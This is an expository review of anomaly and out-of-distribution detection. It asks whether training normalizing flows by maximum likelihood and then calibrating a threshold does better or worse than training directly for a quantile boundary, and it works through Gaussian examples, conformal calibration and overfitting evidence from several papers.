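# Maximum-likelihood and quantile-targeted training for anomaly and out-of-distribution detection

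## What does a detector trained only on normal data have to learn?

Anomaly detection is the task of finding inputs that do not fit the pattern of a dataset, such as a fraudulent payment among ordinary ones or readings from an aircraft engine that has begun to fail. Researchers call such an input an anomaly, an outlier or an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. The data that set the pattern are called normal data, inliers or in-distribution data. Some authors give these words different meanings. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) gives the example of a collection of cats, where a dog would be an anomaly, a rare breed an outlier and a new breed a novelty. The review then drops the distinction because the same methods apply to all three.

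In most applications the detector has only normal data to learn from, a setting often called one-class learning. Anomalies are rare, producing them can mean wrecking a machine, and future anomalies may look nothing like those already recorded. The normal data are seldom verified to be clean, and anomalies hidden among them are called contamination. A related task is to find the outliers in a single unlabelled dataset that contains both normal and anomalous items. *FlexUOD* (2025), a method for this task, differs from one-class learning in having no separate training and test sets.

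### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A detector gives each input a number, called its score, and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Here, a higher score means a more anomalous input. A false alarm is a normal input that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate, α, is the share of normal inputs it flags. A miss is an anomaly that the detector accepts. Raising the threshold lowers α but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. A hospital worried about missed cases will tolerate a larger α than an operator monitoring millions of log lines a day.

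A detector can avoid false alarms entirely by accepting every input. Holding the false alarm rate at a chosen level α, such as 5%, is also easy because normal data are plentiful. We can score a held-out set of normal data and place the threshold so that 5% of the scores lie beyond it. This step, called calibration, works for any score. Even a detector that scores inputs at random will have a 5% false alarm rate after calibration, but it will also miss 95% of the anomalies. Training therefore has to produce a score that keeps misses low at the chosen α, without seeing any anomalies.

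Benchmarks include labelled anomalies, but only for testing, and two metrics are most common. To illustrate both, suppose a detector gives twenty normal inputs the scores 1, 2, 3, ..., 20 and five anomalies the scores 12.5, 18.5, 22, 25 and 40.

FPR95 is the share of anomalies wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of normal data. Here the detector must accept nineteen of the twenty normal examples, so it accepts every score up to 19. It therefore also accepts two of the five anomalies, those at 12.5 and 18.5, which gives an FPR95 of 40%. Lower is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate", which can mislead because "positive" here means accepted as normal. The false alarm rate is the share of normal data rejected, which the threshold fixes at 5%.

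AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random anomaly outscores a random normal input, so we can compute it by counting pairs. There are 20 × 5 = 100 pairs. The anomaly at 12.5 outscores 12 normal inputs, the one at 18.5 outscores 18, and the other three outscore all 20 each. The order is therefore right in 12 + 18 + 60 = 90 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.5 on average for random scores.

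The two metrics can move quite independently, as small changes to the list show:

| Scores of the five anomalies | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5, 18.5, 22, 25, 40 | 40% | 0.90 |
| 12.5, 19.5, 22, 25, 40 | 20% | 0.91 |
| 2.5, 18.5, 22, 25, 40 | 40% | 0.80 |

Moving one missed anomaly just across the boundary halves FPR95 and barely changes AUROC. Moving a missed anomaly deeper into the normal region lowers AUROC by a tenth but doesn't change FPR95. Any benefit from a method that concentrates on one boundary should therefore appear in FPR95 before AUROC.

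### Density and maximum likelihood

A detector usually computes its score from a probability density p(x), which is the probability per unit of volume around the point x. The density is high where data are concentrated and low where they are sparse. The score is −log p(x), which grows as the density falls.

Nobody hands over the true density, so a model has to estimate it from samples. Maximum-likelihood training picks a family of densities with adjustable parameters θ and looks for the θ that minimises

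$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_i),$$

the average negative log density over the n training samples. Every density must integrate to one, so a model can raise the density in one place only by lowering it somewhere else. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, explain why this is a sensible target. With unlimited data the average becomes the cross entropy between the true density and the model. That equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two densities coincide. An unrestricted model with unlimited data would thus recover the true density.

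The oldest version fits a multivariate Gaussian. Maximum likelihood sets its mean and covariance to those of the sample, and ranking inputs by density is then equivalent to ranking them by Mahalanobis distance, which is distance from the mean relative to the data's spread in each direction. Real data are rarely Gaussian. Kernel density estimators, which sum a small bump placed on every training point, can fit other shapes, but the number of samples they need for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the dimension. Among deep generative models, generative adversarial networks provide no usable density, and variational autoencoders provide only a lower bound on it. Normalizing flows give the exact density, which is why they are central to the dispute between density fitting and quantile-targeted training.

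### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network f that maps each input x to a latent point z = f(x) of the same dimension. Training shapes f so that the latent points follow a simple base distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of any input:

$$\log p_X(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|.$$

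The first term gives the density of the latent point under the base distribution. The second contains the determinant of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f. The determinant's absolute value is the factor by which f scales a tiny volume around x. For example, if one-dimensional data have a standard deviation of 10 and f(x) = x/10, the latent points have a standard deviation of 1 and a peak density of about 0.4. The data have a peak density of about 0.04 because the same probability covers ten times the length, and the determinant supplies this factor of 1/10.

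The determinant also prevents the network from achieving a high likelihood without learning the data's distribution. Without it, the network could map all the training data close to the latent origin, where the Gaussian density is highest. Dinh, Krueger and Bengio (2014) point out in *NICE* that the determinant penalises this contraction.

For a general network in thousands of dimensions, the determinant would be ruinously expensive. NICE avoids the cost with a layer called additive coupling. The layer splits its input into two parts, x₁ and x₂, and outputs

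$$y_1 = x_1,\qquad y_2 = x_2 + m(x_1),$$

where m can be any neural network. Undoing the layer only takes a subtraction. Its Jacobian is triangular with ones on the diagonal, so the determinant is 1 whatever m does. The layer slides points past one another without changing volume, much as pushing a deck of cards sideways changes its outline but not the amount of card. Several such layers in a row, with the two parts swapping roles, can bend space in complicated ways. A last step multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, and these factors are the same for every input. The whole network therefore changes volume by one constant factor everywhere.

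Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, lifted that restriction with affine coupling:

$$y_1 = x_1,\qquad y_2 = x_2\odot\exp(s(x_1)) + t(x_1).$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, and s and t are neural networks. The log-determinant is now the sum of the entries of s(x₁), which depends on the input. In two dimensions with s(x₁) = x₁, the layer barely changes areas near x₁ = 0, enlarges them about 2.7 times near x₁ = 1, and shrinks them by the same factor near x₁ = −1. Kingma and Dhariwal (2018) built the image model Glow on this design, adding a rescaling layer and an invertible mixing of the image channels. The determinant of each added layer is the same for every input, so only the affine coupling makes the log-determinant vary. Kingma and Dhariwal also ran versions with additive coupling and found that the affine ones converged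 faster.

Maziarka, Śmieja and colleagues (2020), in *OneFlow*, sort flows by this property into constant-determinant flows, such as NICE, and general flows, such as RealNVP. The distinction matters a good deal for detection. With a Gaussian base and a constant determinant, the formula reduces to

$$\log p_X(x) = \text{constant} - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f(x)\rVert^2,$$

and ranking inputs by density is the same as ranking them by the distance of their latent points from the origin. The region where the density exceeds a cut-off is whatever f maps into a ball. In a general flow an input can also earn a high density by sitting where f expands space strongly, so a ball in latent space and a cut on the density pick out different regions. The constant-determinant flow pays for its simplicity in flexibility. Its density has a single peak, and it cannot make one cluster dense and another diffuse by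 stretching them differently.

### The smallest region that holds 95% of the data

A threshold on any score defines a region of accepted inputs. For a given α, many regions hold a share 1 − α of the normal data. For a standard Gaussian, the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 holds 95%, and so does the half-line below 1.645. The half-line is the worse choice because it accepts −1,000 as normal.

The minimum-volume set of mass 1 − α is the smallest region that contains at least a share 1 − α of the distribution. A small region is preferable because anomalies could turn up anywhere. If they fall uniformly over some large bounded space, the share that lands inside a region and goes undetected is the region's volume divided by the volume of the space, so the smallest region misses the fewest. Some well-known detectors, including kernel density estimation, make this assumption implicitly. It can be badly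 wrong, since real faults and frauds may cluster, but it is a natural default when there are no anomalies to study. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets* (Scott and Nowak, 2006) defines the sets relative to a reference measure of volume that the user must supply. Measuring volume after taking logarithms of the data, for instance, can change which region is smallest.

In *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) start from the idea that anomalies are not concentrated and arrive at density level sets, the regions where the density exceeds a cut-off. Under mild conditions, these are the minimum-volume sets.

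Let p be the true density, and choose the cut-off t so that the region C = {x : p(x) > t} has probability exactly 1 − α. Let A be any other region with probability at least 1 − α. Remove what A and C have in common. The rest of A must hold at least as much probability as the rest of C:

$$P(C\setminus A)\le P(A\setminus C).$$

Everywhere in C the density is above t, so P(C∖A) ≥ t · vol(C∖A). Outside C it is at most t, so P(A∖C) ≤ t · vol(A∖C). Chaining the three inequalities gives

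$$t\cdot\mathrm{vol}(C\setminus A)\le t\cdot\mathrm{vol}(A\setminus C).$$

Divide by t, which is positive, and add back the volume of the common part. The result is vol(C) ≤ vol(A), so no competitor is smaller. ∎

The proof needs a density cut-off with a mass of exactly 1 − α above it. Clémençon and Thomas (2017), in *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking*, assume that the density is bounded and has no flat parts, meaning that no single density level holds a positive share of the data. The minimum-volume set is then unique, apart from differences of zero volume. (They write α for the mass kept, so their 0.95 is 0.05 here.) A uniform distribution has a flat density, so any region with 95% of its volume is as good as any other, and no cut-off can select one.

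The argument holds for any α, so the true density is the right score for every false alarm rate. Any increasing function of the density, such as its logarithm, works equally well because only the ranking matters. Thomas, Feuillard and Gramfort (2015), in *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation*, connect this to the benchmark metrics by showing that making the regions small across all probability masses is equivalent to maximising AUROC against uniformly distributed anomalies.

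### Fit and then cut, or train for the cut

If the true density were known, cutting it at the right level would give the same region as searching directly for the smallest region that contains 95% of the data. The two approaches differ only because the model family is limited, the sample is finite and the optimiser stops short of the best solution. The estimated density is therefore more accurate in some places than in others. For a detector with a fixed α, errors deep inside the normal region are harmless as long as they do not push a point's estimated density below the threshold.

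The main argument for learning only the boundary is that it generally takes less data. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* notes that estimating a full density amounts to estimating the level sets for all values of α and then discarding all but one, which generally requires the most samples. It cites the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's principle that, when data are limited, one should not solve a more general problem as a step towards the one at hand. Another concern is that classical methods mostly capture regularities near the centre of a distribution, as Clémençon and Sabourin (2026) observe in *Weak Signals and Heavy Tails*, whereas a 95% boundary lies far from the centre.

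A full density, by contrast, ranks every input, so a user who wants to lower the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% only has to move the threshold. With a region trained for one α, this isn't guaranteed to work. Thomas and colleagues also found a case in which training directly for the target region worked worse than learning a score and calibrating it afterwards. They used the one-class support vector machine, a kernel method with a parameter that caps the share of training points left outside the region. On samples from a Gaussian mixture, setting that parameter for a 95% region gave a poor approximation to the true one at every kernel width. When they let the machine leave up to 40% of the points outside, its score followed the tail of the distribution well, and they could then move the cut-off until 95% of a held-out sample fell inside.

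That example used a kernel method on a toy distribution. The choice is sharper with deep flows, because we can train the same network either by maximum likelihood over all the samples or with a loss tied to a single quantile, as in OneFlow and in QuantOD, the method of *Quantile-Based Maximum Likelihood Training for Outlier Detection* (2023). The question is whether it is better to fit the density and then set a threshold, or to train for the threshold directly.

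## How can a density fitted to all the data put the boundary in the wrong place?

Maximum-likelihood training fits a density to every sample, including the many that lie deep inside the normal region, far from any threshold. In a remark on their loss function, Maziarka and colleagues argue that this is the wrong emphasis for a detector, because the gradient comes from all points, which "could lead to an overfitting and not optimal setting of the ...". They offer no proof. Overfitting comes from having too few samples, but a density can misplace the border even with unlimited data, in two ways that need different fixes.

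The boundary can be wrong because the threshold is wrong or because the fitted density has the wrong shape. If only the threshold is wrong, the score still ranks inputs in the right order, but a detector meant to flag 5% of normal data might flag only 2%. Moving the threshold fixes this. If the shape is wrong, the score ranks some inputs in the wrong order. Moving the threshold then resizes the accepted region, but no threshold yields the smallest region that holds 95% of the data.

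The usual metrics reflect only errors of shape. AUROC depends only on the ranking, and FPR95 takes its threshold from the scores of normal test data, so a badly placed built-in threshold doesn't affect either. Quantile training can therefore do better on these metrics only by producing a better ranking. Maziarka and colleagues give the likelihood-trained flow the smallest latent ball that covers 95% of the data, which should also leave only shape to compare. But they add that the Gaussian prior determines the ball. If that means they calculated the radius from the Gaussian rather than the data, a cut-off error could still affect their comparison.

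### A Gaussian pulled off centre

Suppose 98% of the data follow N(0, 1), the Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and 2% follow N(10, 1). The small group could be contamination or a rare kind of normal input; the arithmetic is the same. The model is a single Gaussian, and maximum likelihood gives it the mean and variance of the whole dataset:

$$\mu = 0.02\times 10 = 0.2,\qquad \sigma^2 = 1 + 0.98\times 0.2^2 + 0.02\times 9.8^2 = 2.96.$$

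The standard deviation is 1.72, so the model's own 95% interval is 0.2 ± 1.96 × 1.72, or −3.17 to 3.57, which is 6.74 wide. This interval excludes the small cluster and only a little of the large one (less than 0.1%), so the model flags about 2.1% of the data instead of 5%.

We can keep the same model, which scores inputs by their distance from 0.2, and calibrate the cut-off by shrinking the interval until exactly 95% of the data fall inside. The interval then runs from −2.00 to 2.40, a width of 4.41. The shortest interval that holds 95% of the data runs from −2.16 to 2.16, a width of 4.32. Calibration has removed about 96% of the excess width. The remaining error is one of shape, because the centre is still at 0.2. As a result, the detector wrongly accepts an input at 2.3 and wrongly flags one at −2.1.

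If the anomalies fall uniformly on a stretch 100 units long that covers all three intervals, a detector with a wider interval misses more of them. The uncalibrated detector misses 6.7%, the calibrated one 4.4% and the best possible one 4.3%. Width can matter even when the anomalies are not uniform. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs* (Root, Saligrama and Qian, 2018) points out that if the density of the anomalies never exceeds some constant C, the miss rate is at most C times the volume of the accepted region.

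Calibration does well here for a reason that doesn't generalise. The stray cluster nearly tripled the variance, but in one dimension the variance only rescales the score and leaves the ranking alone. Only the mean affects the ranking, and it moved by just 0.2. Two variations show what happens when the damage is of another kind:

| Data | Width of the model's own 95% interval | Share of data it flags | Width after calibration | Shortest interval holding 95% | Smallest region of any form holding 95% |
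|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% at 0, 2% at 10 | 6.74 | 2.1% | 4.41 | 4.32 | 4.32 |
| 98% at 0, 2% at 50 | 27.72 | 2.0% | 5.75 | 4.32 | 4.32 |
| 50% at 0, 50% at 10 | 19.99 | about 1 in 3 million | 13.29 | 13.29 | 7.84 |

Moving the stray 2% out to 50 shifts the mean to 1. Calibration still removes most of the excess width, but the interval remains a third wider than necessary.

For the equal clusters in the last row, the problem is the family of models. A single Gaussian fitted to both clusters has its mean at 5, in the empty gap between them, so an input there gets the most normal score of all. No cut-off can accept both clusters and reject the gap. A method that searched directly for the shortest interval would arrive at the same 13.29, so only a more flexible family can fix the problem. Likelihood is the cause only when the family contains a better region than the one that training found,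 as in the first two rows.

The excess left after calibration is larger in two dimensions. If 98% of the data comes from a round Gaussian at the origin and 2% from another at (10, 0), each with variance 1 in every direction, the fitted Gaussian has variance 2.96 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Its contours are therefore ellipses stretched towards the stray cluster, and calibration can shrink them without making them round. By numerical integration, the calibrated ellipse has an area of about 27.8, while the smallest region holding 95% of the data is a disc with an area of 21.9. The excess is 27%, compared with 2% in one dimension with the same share of stray points at the same distance.

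A flow is much more flexible than a single Gaussian and can often fit a small distant cluster without distorting its fit to the large one. The example therefore shows how fitting all the data can misplace the boundary, but it is little evidence of how large the error would be with a real flow.

### What calibration guarantees

The simplest calibration counts how many held-out normal inputs score at least as high as the new one. Conformal prediction, a family of methods for attaching error guarantees to any model, turns the count into a p-value. With n calibration inputs that took no part in training, the p-value of a new input x is

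$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(x_i)\ge s(x)\}}{n+1},$$

and the detector flags x if this is at most α. With 999 calibration inputs and α = 5%, it flags x when at most 49 of them score as high.

Calibration guarantees that a normal input raises an alarm with probability at most α. The guarantee assumes only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration inputs and the new input is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Under this assumption, the new input's score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. For α = 5%, the chance that it lands in the top 5% is therefore at most 5%. This argument doesn't depend on the density or the quality of the model, so calibration works for any score.

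The 5% false alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets, and a user has only one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that a large fraction of practitioners can end up with an "unlucky" set and a false alarm rate that stays above the target. If the scores have no ties, the rate varies across calibration sets according to a beta distribution. With a 5% target, its standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points for 999 calibration inputs and 2.2 points for 99. Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values so that the guarantee holds for at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets, though this misses some outliers that would otherwise be detected. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives the same kind of guarantee for a single α by searching for a stricter cut-off, at which the false alarm rate exceeds α with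 probability only δ under the beta distribution.

Small calibration sets also limit how low α can be, because no p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1). Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, set thresholds for a gauge-reading robot from 45 videos of successful inspections and 37 of failed ones. With 45 scores, the smallest possible p-value is 2.2%. They don't claim the conformal guarantee, since lighting, operators and worn hardware can break exchangeability. They set the cut-off at a chosen quantile and accept that some anomalies will score below it. The system still distinguished successes, known failures and anomalies with over 90% accuracy.

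Contamination of the calibration data also breaks the symmetry, usually by making the detector more cautious about flagging points. Hidden anomalies tend to occupy the top ranks, which moves the cut-off outwards. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) gives a similar explanation for why standard conformal p-values become conservative. In the Gaussian example, if the 2% at 10 are anomalies, the shortest interval holding 95% of the mixed data flags only 3.1% of the truly normal data. This is below the 5% the user asked for, and the wider interval misses more anomalies.

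A false alarm rate is also a rate per input, so even a low rate can produce many false alarms when there are many inputs. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) calibrates at α = 0.1% on data that arrive every ten seconds, which gives about one false alarm every three hours. The share of alerts that are false can also be high even when α is modest. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are anomalies and α is 5%, about 495 normal inputs raise alarms, so 83% of alerts are false even if the detector catches every anomaly. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can limit the expected share of false alerts by applying a stricter cut-off to the conformal p-values of a whole batch. In *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) tried this on the Shuttle benchmark with 1,000 calibration inputs and a target of 20%. The detector found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of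 its alerts were false.

### The same false alarm rate, very different misses

None of this measures how many anomalies go undetected. That number varied widely in a recent benchmark from particle physics. The ATLAS experiment at CERN records data in short blocks, and staff must reject the blocks in which part of the detector was faulty. In *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data*, Wang (2026) injected eight types of fault into some of 39,828 blocks from 217 runs. Wang calibrated every score on earlier runs for a target false alarm rate of 1%, then tested it on later runs.

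The best detector, a classifier trained on examples of faults, caught 43% of the faulty blocks at a false-alarm rate of 1.0%. At the same rate, a scan for typical patterns of failure, which needs no such training, caught 25%, and a test given the correct pattern in advance caught 63%. The classifier caught only 18% of faults of types missing from its training, although adding generic synthetic failures to the training raised this to 34%. Calibration kept the classifier's false-alarm rate at its target, but the share of faults caught depended on the quality of the score.

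Wang treated exchangeability as an assumption to check. Blocks from different runs look very different. A measure of mismatch that would be about 1 for pure counting noise has a median of 5.9 between runs and 1.1 within a run. Methods that compared a block with an average over many runs failed. The competitive methods scored each block against the rest of its own run. These scores behave almost the same way from one run to the next, so a threshold from old runs also works on new ones. The choice of score can therefore also determine whether calibration works.

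*ContraLog* (2026), a detector for computer log files, offers a rough way to separate the two errors on real data. Its cut-off is the 95th percentile of the scores on normal training data. One can use the test labels afterwards to find the cut-off with the highest F1, the harmonic mean of the share of alerts that are correct and the share of anomalies found. On the three datasets, the best cut-offs were at percentiles 96.1, 97.9 and 96.7, all slightly above the default. The best F1 scores were 97.07 on BGL and 97.81 on Thunderbird, but only 83.94 on HDFS. No other cut-off on the same score would raise the HDFS result. The shortfall may come from the model or from anomalies that look just like normal logs, and these causes can't be separated using F1 alone.

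Calibration can target quantities other than the false alarm rate. In *Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants*, Estievenart, Patra and Ben Taieb (2025) use Learn then Test to keep a chosen risk below α with probability at least 1 − δ. Their system applies two thresholds to infrared images of solar receivers. It accepts images below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and passes the rest to an expert. For each candidate pair of thresholds, they use labelled calibration images to test the hypothesis that the risk exceeds α. They keep the pairs for which this hypothesis is rejected after correcting for the number of pairs tried. From these, they choose the pair with the lowest sum of miss rate, false alarm rate and share of images passed to the expert. Measuring the miss rate requires labelled anomalies, which a purely one-class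 setting lacks.

With α and δ both at 10%, the false alarm rate stayed under control through five months of operation at one plant and six at the other. The score came from a normalizing flow trained by maximum likelihood, which reached an AUROC of 94.25% and 91.93% at the two plants, against 89.81% and 84.2% for the runner-up. Estievenart and colleagues compared two scores from this flow, the negative log density and the distance of the latent point from the origin, and found that the density gave more consistent results in deployment. A flow fitted to all the data can evidently be a good detector with a calibrated cut-off.

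### Is density estimation a harder problem than necessary?

Calibration doesn't change the shape of the region learned in training, so the case for quantile objectives has to rest on shape. The theoretical support for this case is Vapnik's principle, which Scott and Nowak made precise for minimum-volume sets. Their method doesn't estimate a density. The user picks a family of candidate regions, such as intervals, ellipsoids or unions of grid cells, and the method returns the smallest-volume candidate that contains at least a share 1 − α − φ of the training sample.

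The tolerance φ bounds how far any candidate region's share of the sample can be from its true probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, this bound holds for every candidate at once. In that case, the best candidate G*, the smallest with true probability at least 1 − α, has a sample share of at least 1 − α − φ. The method therefore considers G* and cannot return a larger region. The region it returns also has a sample share of at least 1 − α − φ, so its true probability is at least 1 − α − 2φ, which is at most 2φ below the intended mass.

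For n samples and a family of VC dimension V, the tolerance is

$$\varphi = \sqrt{\frac{32\,\bigl(V\log n + \log(8/\delta)\bigr)}{n}}.$$

The VC dimension V measures how flexible the family is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the candidates can divide into inside and outside in every possible way. The only conditions are that the samples are independent, the user supplies the measure of volume, and V is finite. The distribution need not be smooth or even have a density.

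The guarantee is correspondingly weak. It compares the result only with the best region in the family, and it is very loose. Intervals on a line have V = 2, and with 10,000 samples and δ = 5%, the permitted shortfall 2φ is 55 percentage points. Reducing it to two points takes about ten million samples. Calibrating the finished region on a thousand held-out points determines its mass far more precisely, so calibration is as useful for a direct method as it is for a density.

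The family has to grow with the sample to approach the true minimum-volume set, and the error then depends on the dimension. For regions that decision trees build by repeatedly halving the space, Scott and Nowak prove that the error shrinks like (log n / n)^(1/d) in d dimensions, provided the density is bounded and the boundary is not too rough. If only some of the features affect the density, their number replaces d, and those features needn't be identified in advance. This helps, but direct methods are still subject to the curse of dimensionality. Scott and Nowak describe their own algorithms as practical in low-dimensional settings.

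They objected that theory for the density route typically required the density to be smooth everywhere, while direct methods needed conditions only near the boundary. Three years later, Rigollet and Vert removed that difference in *Optimal rates for plug-in estimators of density level sets* (2009). They studied plug-in estimators, which estimate the density and cut it at a level λ, and proved that the estimate has to be accurate only where the true density is close to λ. Elsewhere, the estimate only has to be on the correct side of λ and can converge arbitrarily slowly.

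Two numbers govern their result. The smoothness β says how well polynomials approximate the density near the boundary. The exponent γ says how sharply the density crosses the level: the volume of the zone where it differs from λ by less than ε, but is not equal to it, must shrink at least as fast as ε^γ. A density that passes through λ with a definite slope has γ = 1. They measure error by integrating |p(x) − λ| over all points on which the estimated and true regions disagree, so a mistake right at the boundary costs little. For a kernel density estimator with a suitable bandwidth, the expected error is at most of order

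$$n^{-(1+\gamma)\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

They also proved that no method, including direct ones, can achieve a better worst-case rate over the same class of densities. In that setting, estimating the density first therefore increases the worst-case error by at most a constant factor.

The result assumes that the samples are independent, the density is bounded, and the product γβ is at most 1. It also assumes that the level λ is positive and known in advance, whereas a user normally specifies α and must infer the level from data. The number of samples needed for a given error grows exponentially with the dimension. With β = γ = 1, halving the error takes 4 times as many samples in two dimensions, 64 times as many in ten, and about two quadrillion times as many in a hundred. Optimal here means that no other method does better under the same assumptions, but the number of samples required can still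 be impractical for images.

Rigollet and Vert blame the poor reputation of plug-in methods partly on unfair comparisons, in which the theorems for plug-in and direct methods rested on different assumptions. They add that direct methods generally require a new optimisation for every level.

The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of estimator. A kernel estimate is local, so in the Gaussian example the samples near 10 contribute nothing to the estimated density near 2. With enough data and a moderate bandwidth, a calibrated kernel estimate therefore recovers the interval from −2.16 to 2.16. The single Gaussian fails because its two parameters are fitted to the whole line, so a cluster at 10 can shift the boundary near 2. Vapnik's principle applies most strongly to estimators like this, where a limited set of parameters has to describe every region. A local method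 does not even need to estimate a density. Root and colleagues rank inputs by the distance to their K-th nearest neighbour and show that, for smooth densities and a suitable K, this ranking converges to the optimal one for every α at once.

The one-class support vector machine lies between the two approaches. As Thomas and colleagues explain, its score is a weighted sum of kernels centred on training points, and the parameter ν controls which points get weight. At ν = 1, all points count equally, and the score is an ordinary kernel density estimate. At small ν, only points on or outside the boundary count. With a well-chosen kernel width, the score converges to the true density in the tail and to a constant where the data are dense. The setting that worked for them is in the middle of this range and left up to 40% of the points outside the boundary.

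Neither theorem covers a normalizing flow trained by maximum likelihood. A flow uses the same weights across the whole input space, as the single Gaussian uses the same mean, but it has far more parameters, and where data are plentiful its fit can depend almost entirely on nearby samples. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much distant samples move its 95% boundary.

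## Does maximum-likelihood training overfit in a way that harms detection?

A density model overfits when it learns quirks of its training sample as well as the underlying distribution. Its log-likelihood keeps rising on the training data but levels off or falls on held-out data from the same source. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) demonstrates this with a flow trained on stars for 150 epochs (passes through the data). The training loss, which is the negative log-likelihood, falls throughout, but the loss on held-out stars stops falling at about epoch 50. The textbook therefore uses the weights from epoch 54, where the held-out loss was lowest.

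Early stopping needs no anomalies and remains routine. *Distillation of a Normalising Flow into a Compact Symbolic Expression* (2026) describes a flow for detecting unusual collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. Its training stops after five epochs without an improvement in validation loss. That loss measures only the fit to normal data, so the best epoch for density estimation need not be the best for detection.

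### A Gaussian fitted to too few samples

Suppose the normal data follow a standard Gaussian in 20 dimensions, and we fit a Gaussian to 100 samples by maximum likelihood. The model family contains the true distribution, so any error comes from the small sample. We score each sample by its squared Mahalanobis distance. The average score over the training samples is exactly 20, because the fitted mean and covariance come from the same samples. The expected score for a new sample is 20 × 101/78 = 25.9. The log density falls by half the squared distance, so the training log-likelihood per sample is on average about 2.9 higher than the held-out one.

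About 95% of training samples score below 30, but a cut-off there gives a false alarm rate of about 29% on new normal inputs, rather than 5%. Calibrating on held-out data raises the cut-off to about 43 and lowers the false alarm rate to 5%.

The region still has the wrong shape. The smallest region that holds 95% of this distribution is a ball, whereas the fit has stretched the accepted region in some directions and squashed it in others. After calibration, the ellipsoid typically has more than six times the volume of the ball, so it misses more than six times as many uniformly spread anomalies. (In 20 dimensions, an average error of 10% in the radius is enough for this.)

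More data or a simpler model reduces this overfitting. With 10,000 samples, the gap in log-likelihood shrinks to about 0.02. Other objectives can overfit too. A search for the smallest ellipsoid around 95 of the 100 training samples would also fit random variation in the sample.

### QuantOD's training curves

The evidence that long likelihood training harms a flow-based detector more than quantile training does comes largely from one comparison in *Quantile-Based Maximum Likelihood Training for Outlier Detection*. The flow is trained on features from a CIFAR-10 image classifier. One version minimises the mean negative log-likelihood of each batch, and the other replaces the mean with the 0.05-quantile of the log-likelihoods. The comparison tracks FPR95 and AUROC at every epoch, with the iSUN image dataset as the outliers. Detection with the mean loss peaks after a few epochs and then worsens,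 while detection with the quantile loss keeps improving. The paper's standard recipe runs for 50 epochs and uses two common guards against overfitting, a dropout rate of 0.3 and a small weight decay.

These curves cover a single outlier dataset, and the paper gives no table of their values. More importantly, it doesn't report the held-out likelihood, so we can't tell whether the flow was overfitting when detection declined. The paper suggests that detection declined because the mean loss raises the likelihood of inliers near the centre more effectively than that of inliers at the boundary. That could happen without any gap between training and held-out likelihood.

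The two losses may also fit at different speeds. The quantile loss depends on at most two samples in each batch of 128, so 50 epochs may be a much shorter training run for it. Its detection performance might also peak and then decline if training continued.

Maziarka and colleagues, who raised the risk of overfitting, trained OneFlow with their own loss for between 100 and 5,000 epochs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. AUROC rose until 1,000 epochs and then stayed flat. This is good evidence that OneFlow tolerates long training on these datasets, but they published no such curve for the likelihood-trained flow.

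### Detection can decline while the density improves

Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) report the missing measurement, in a similar setting, in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*. They trained Glow by maximum likelihood on the features of a CIFAR-10 classifier and used SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, as the outliers. AUROC was 96.1% at epoch 0 and 84.4% at epoch 999. It peaked long before the validation loss began to rise, so for much of the decline the flow was still fitting unseen normal data better. The loss on the SVHN images also fell, which means the flow was assigning more density to the outliers.

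Overfitting cannot explain that part of the decline. It appeared later in the same run, when the training and validation likelihoods diverged. Cook and colleagues also compared three kinds of flow and found that better density models did not detect outliers better. Residual Flow, which they describe as an excellent density estimator, reached 80.3% with CIFAR-100 images as outliers, compared with 86.3% for the older RealNVP.

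A small example shows how this can happen. Divide the space into three regions of equal size, and let the later model match the true distribution exactly:

| Region | Share of normal data | Early model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 30% | 20% |

The average held-out log-likelihood improves from −1.07 to −1.03. AUROC (counting ties as half) rises from 0.57 to 0.60 if the anomalies are spread evenly over the three regions, but drops from 0.85 to 0.65 if they all fall in B, because the early model happened to rank B last. A worse density model can therefore be the better detector when the anomalies are not spread evenly.

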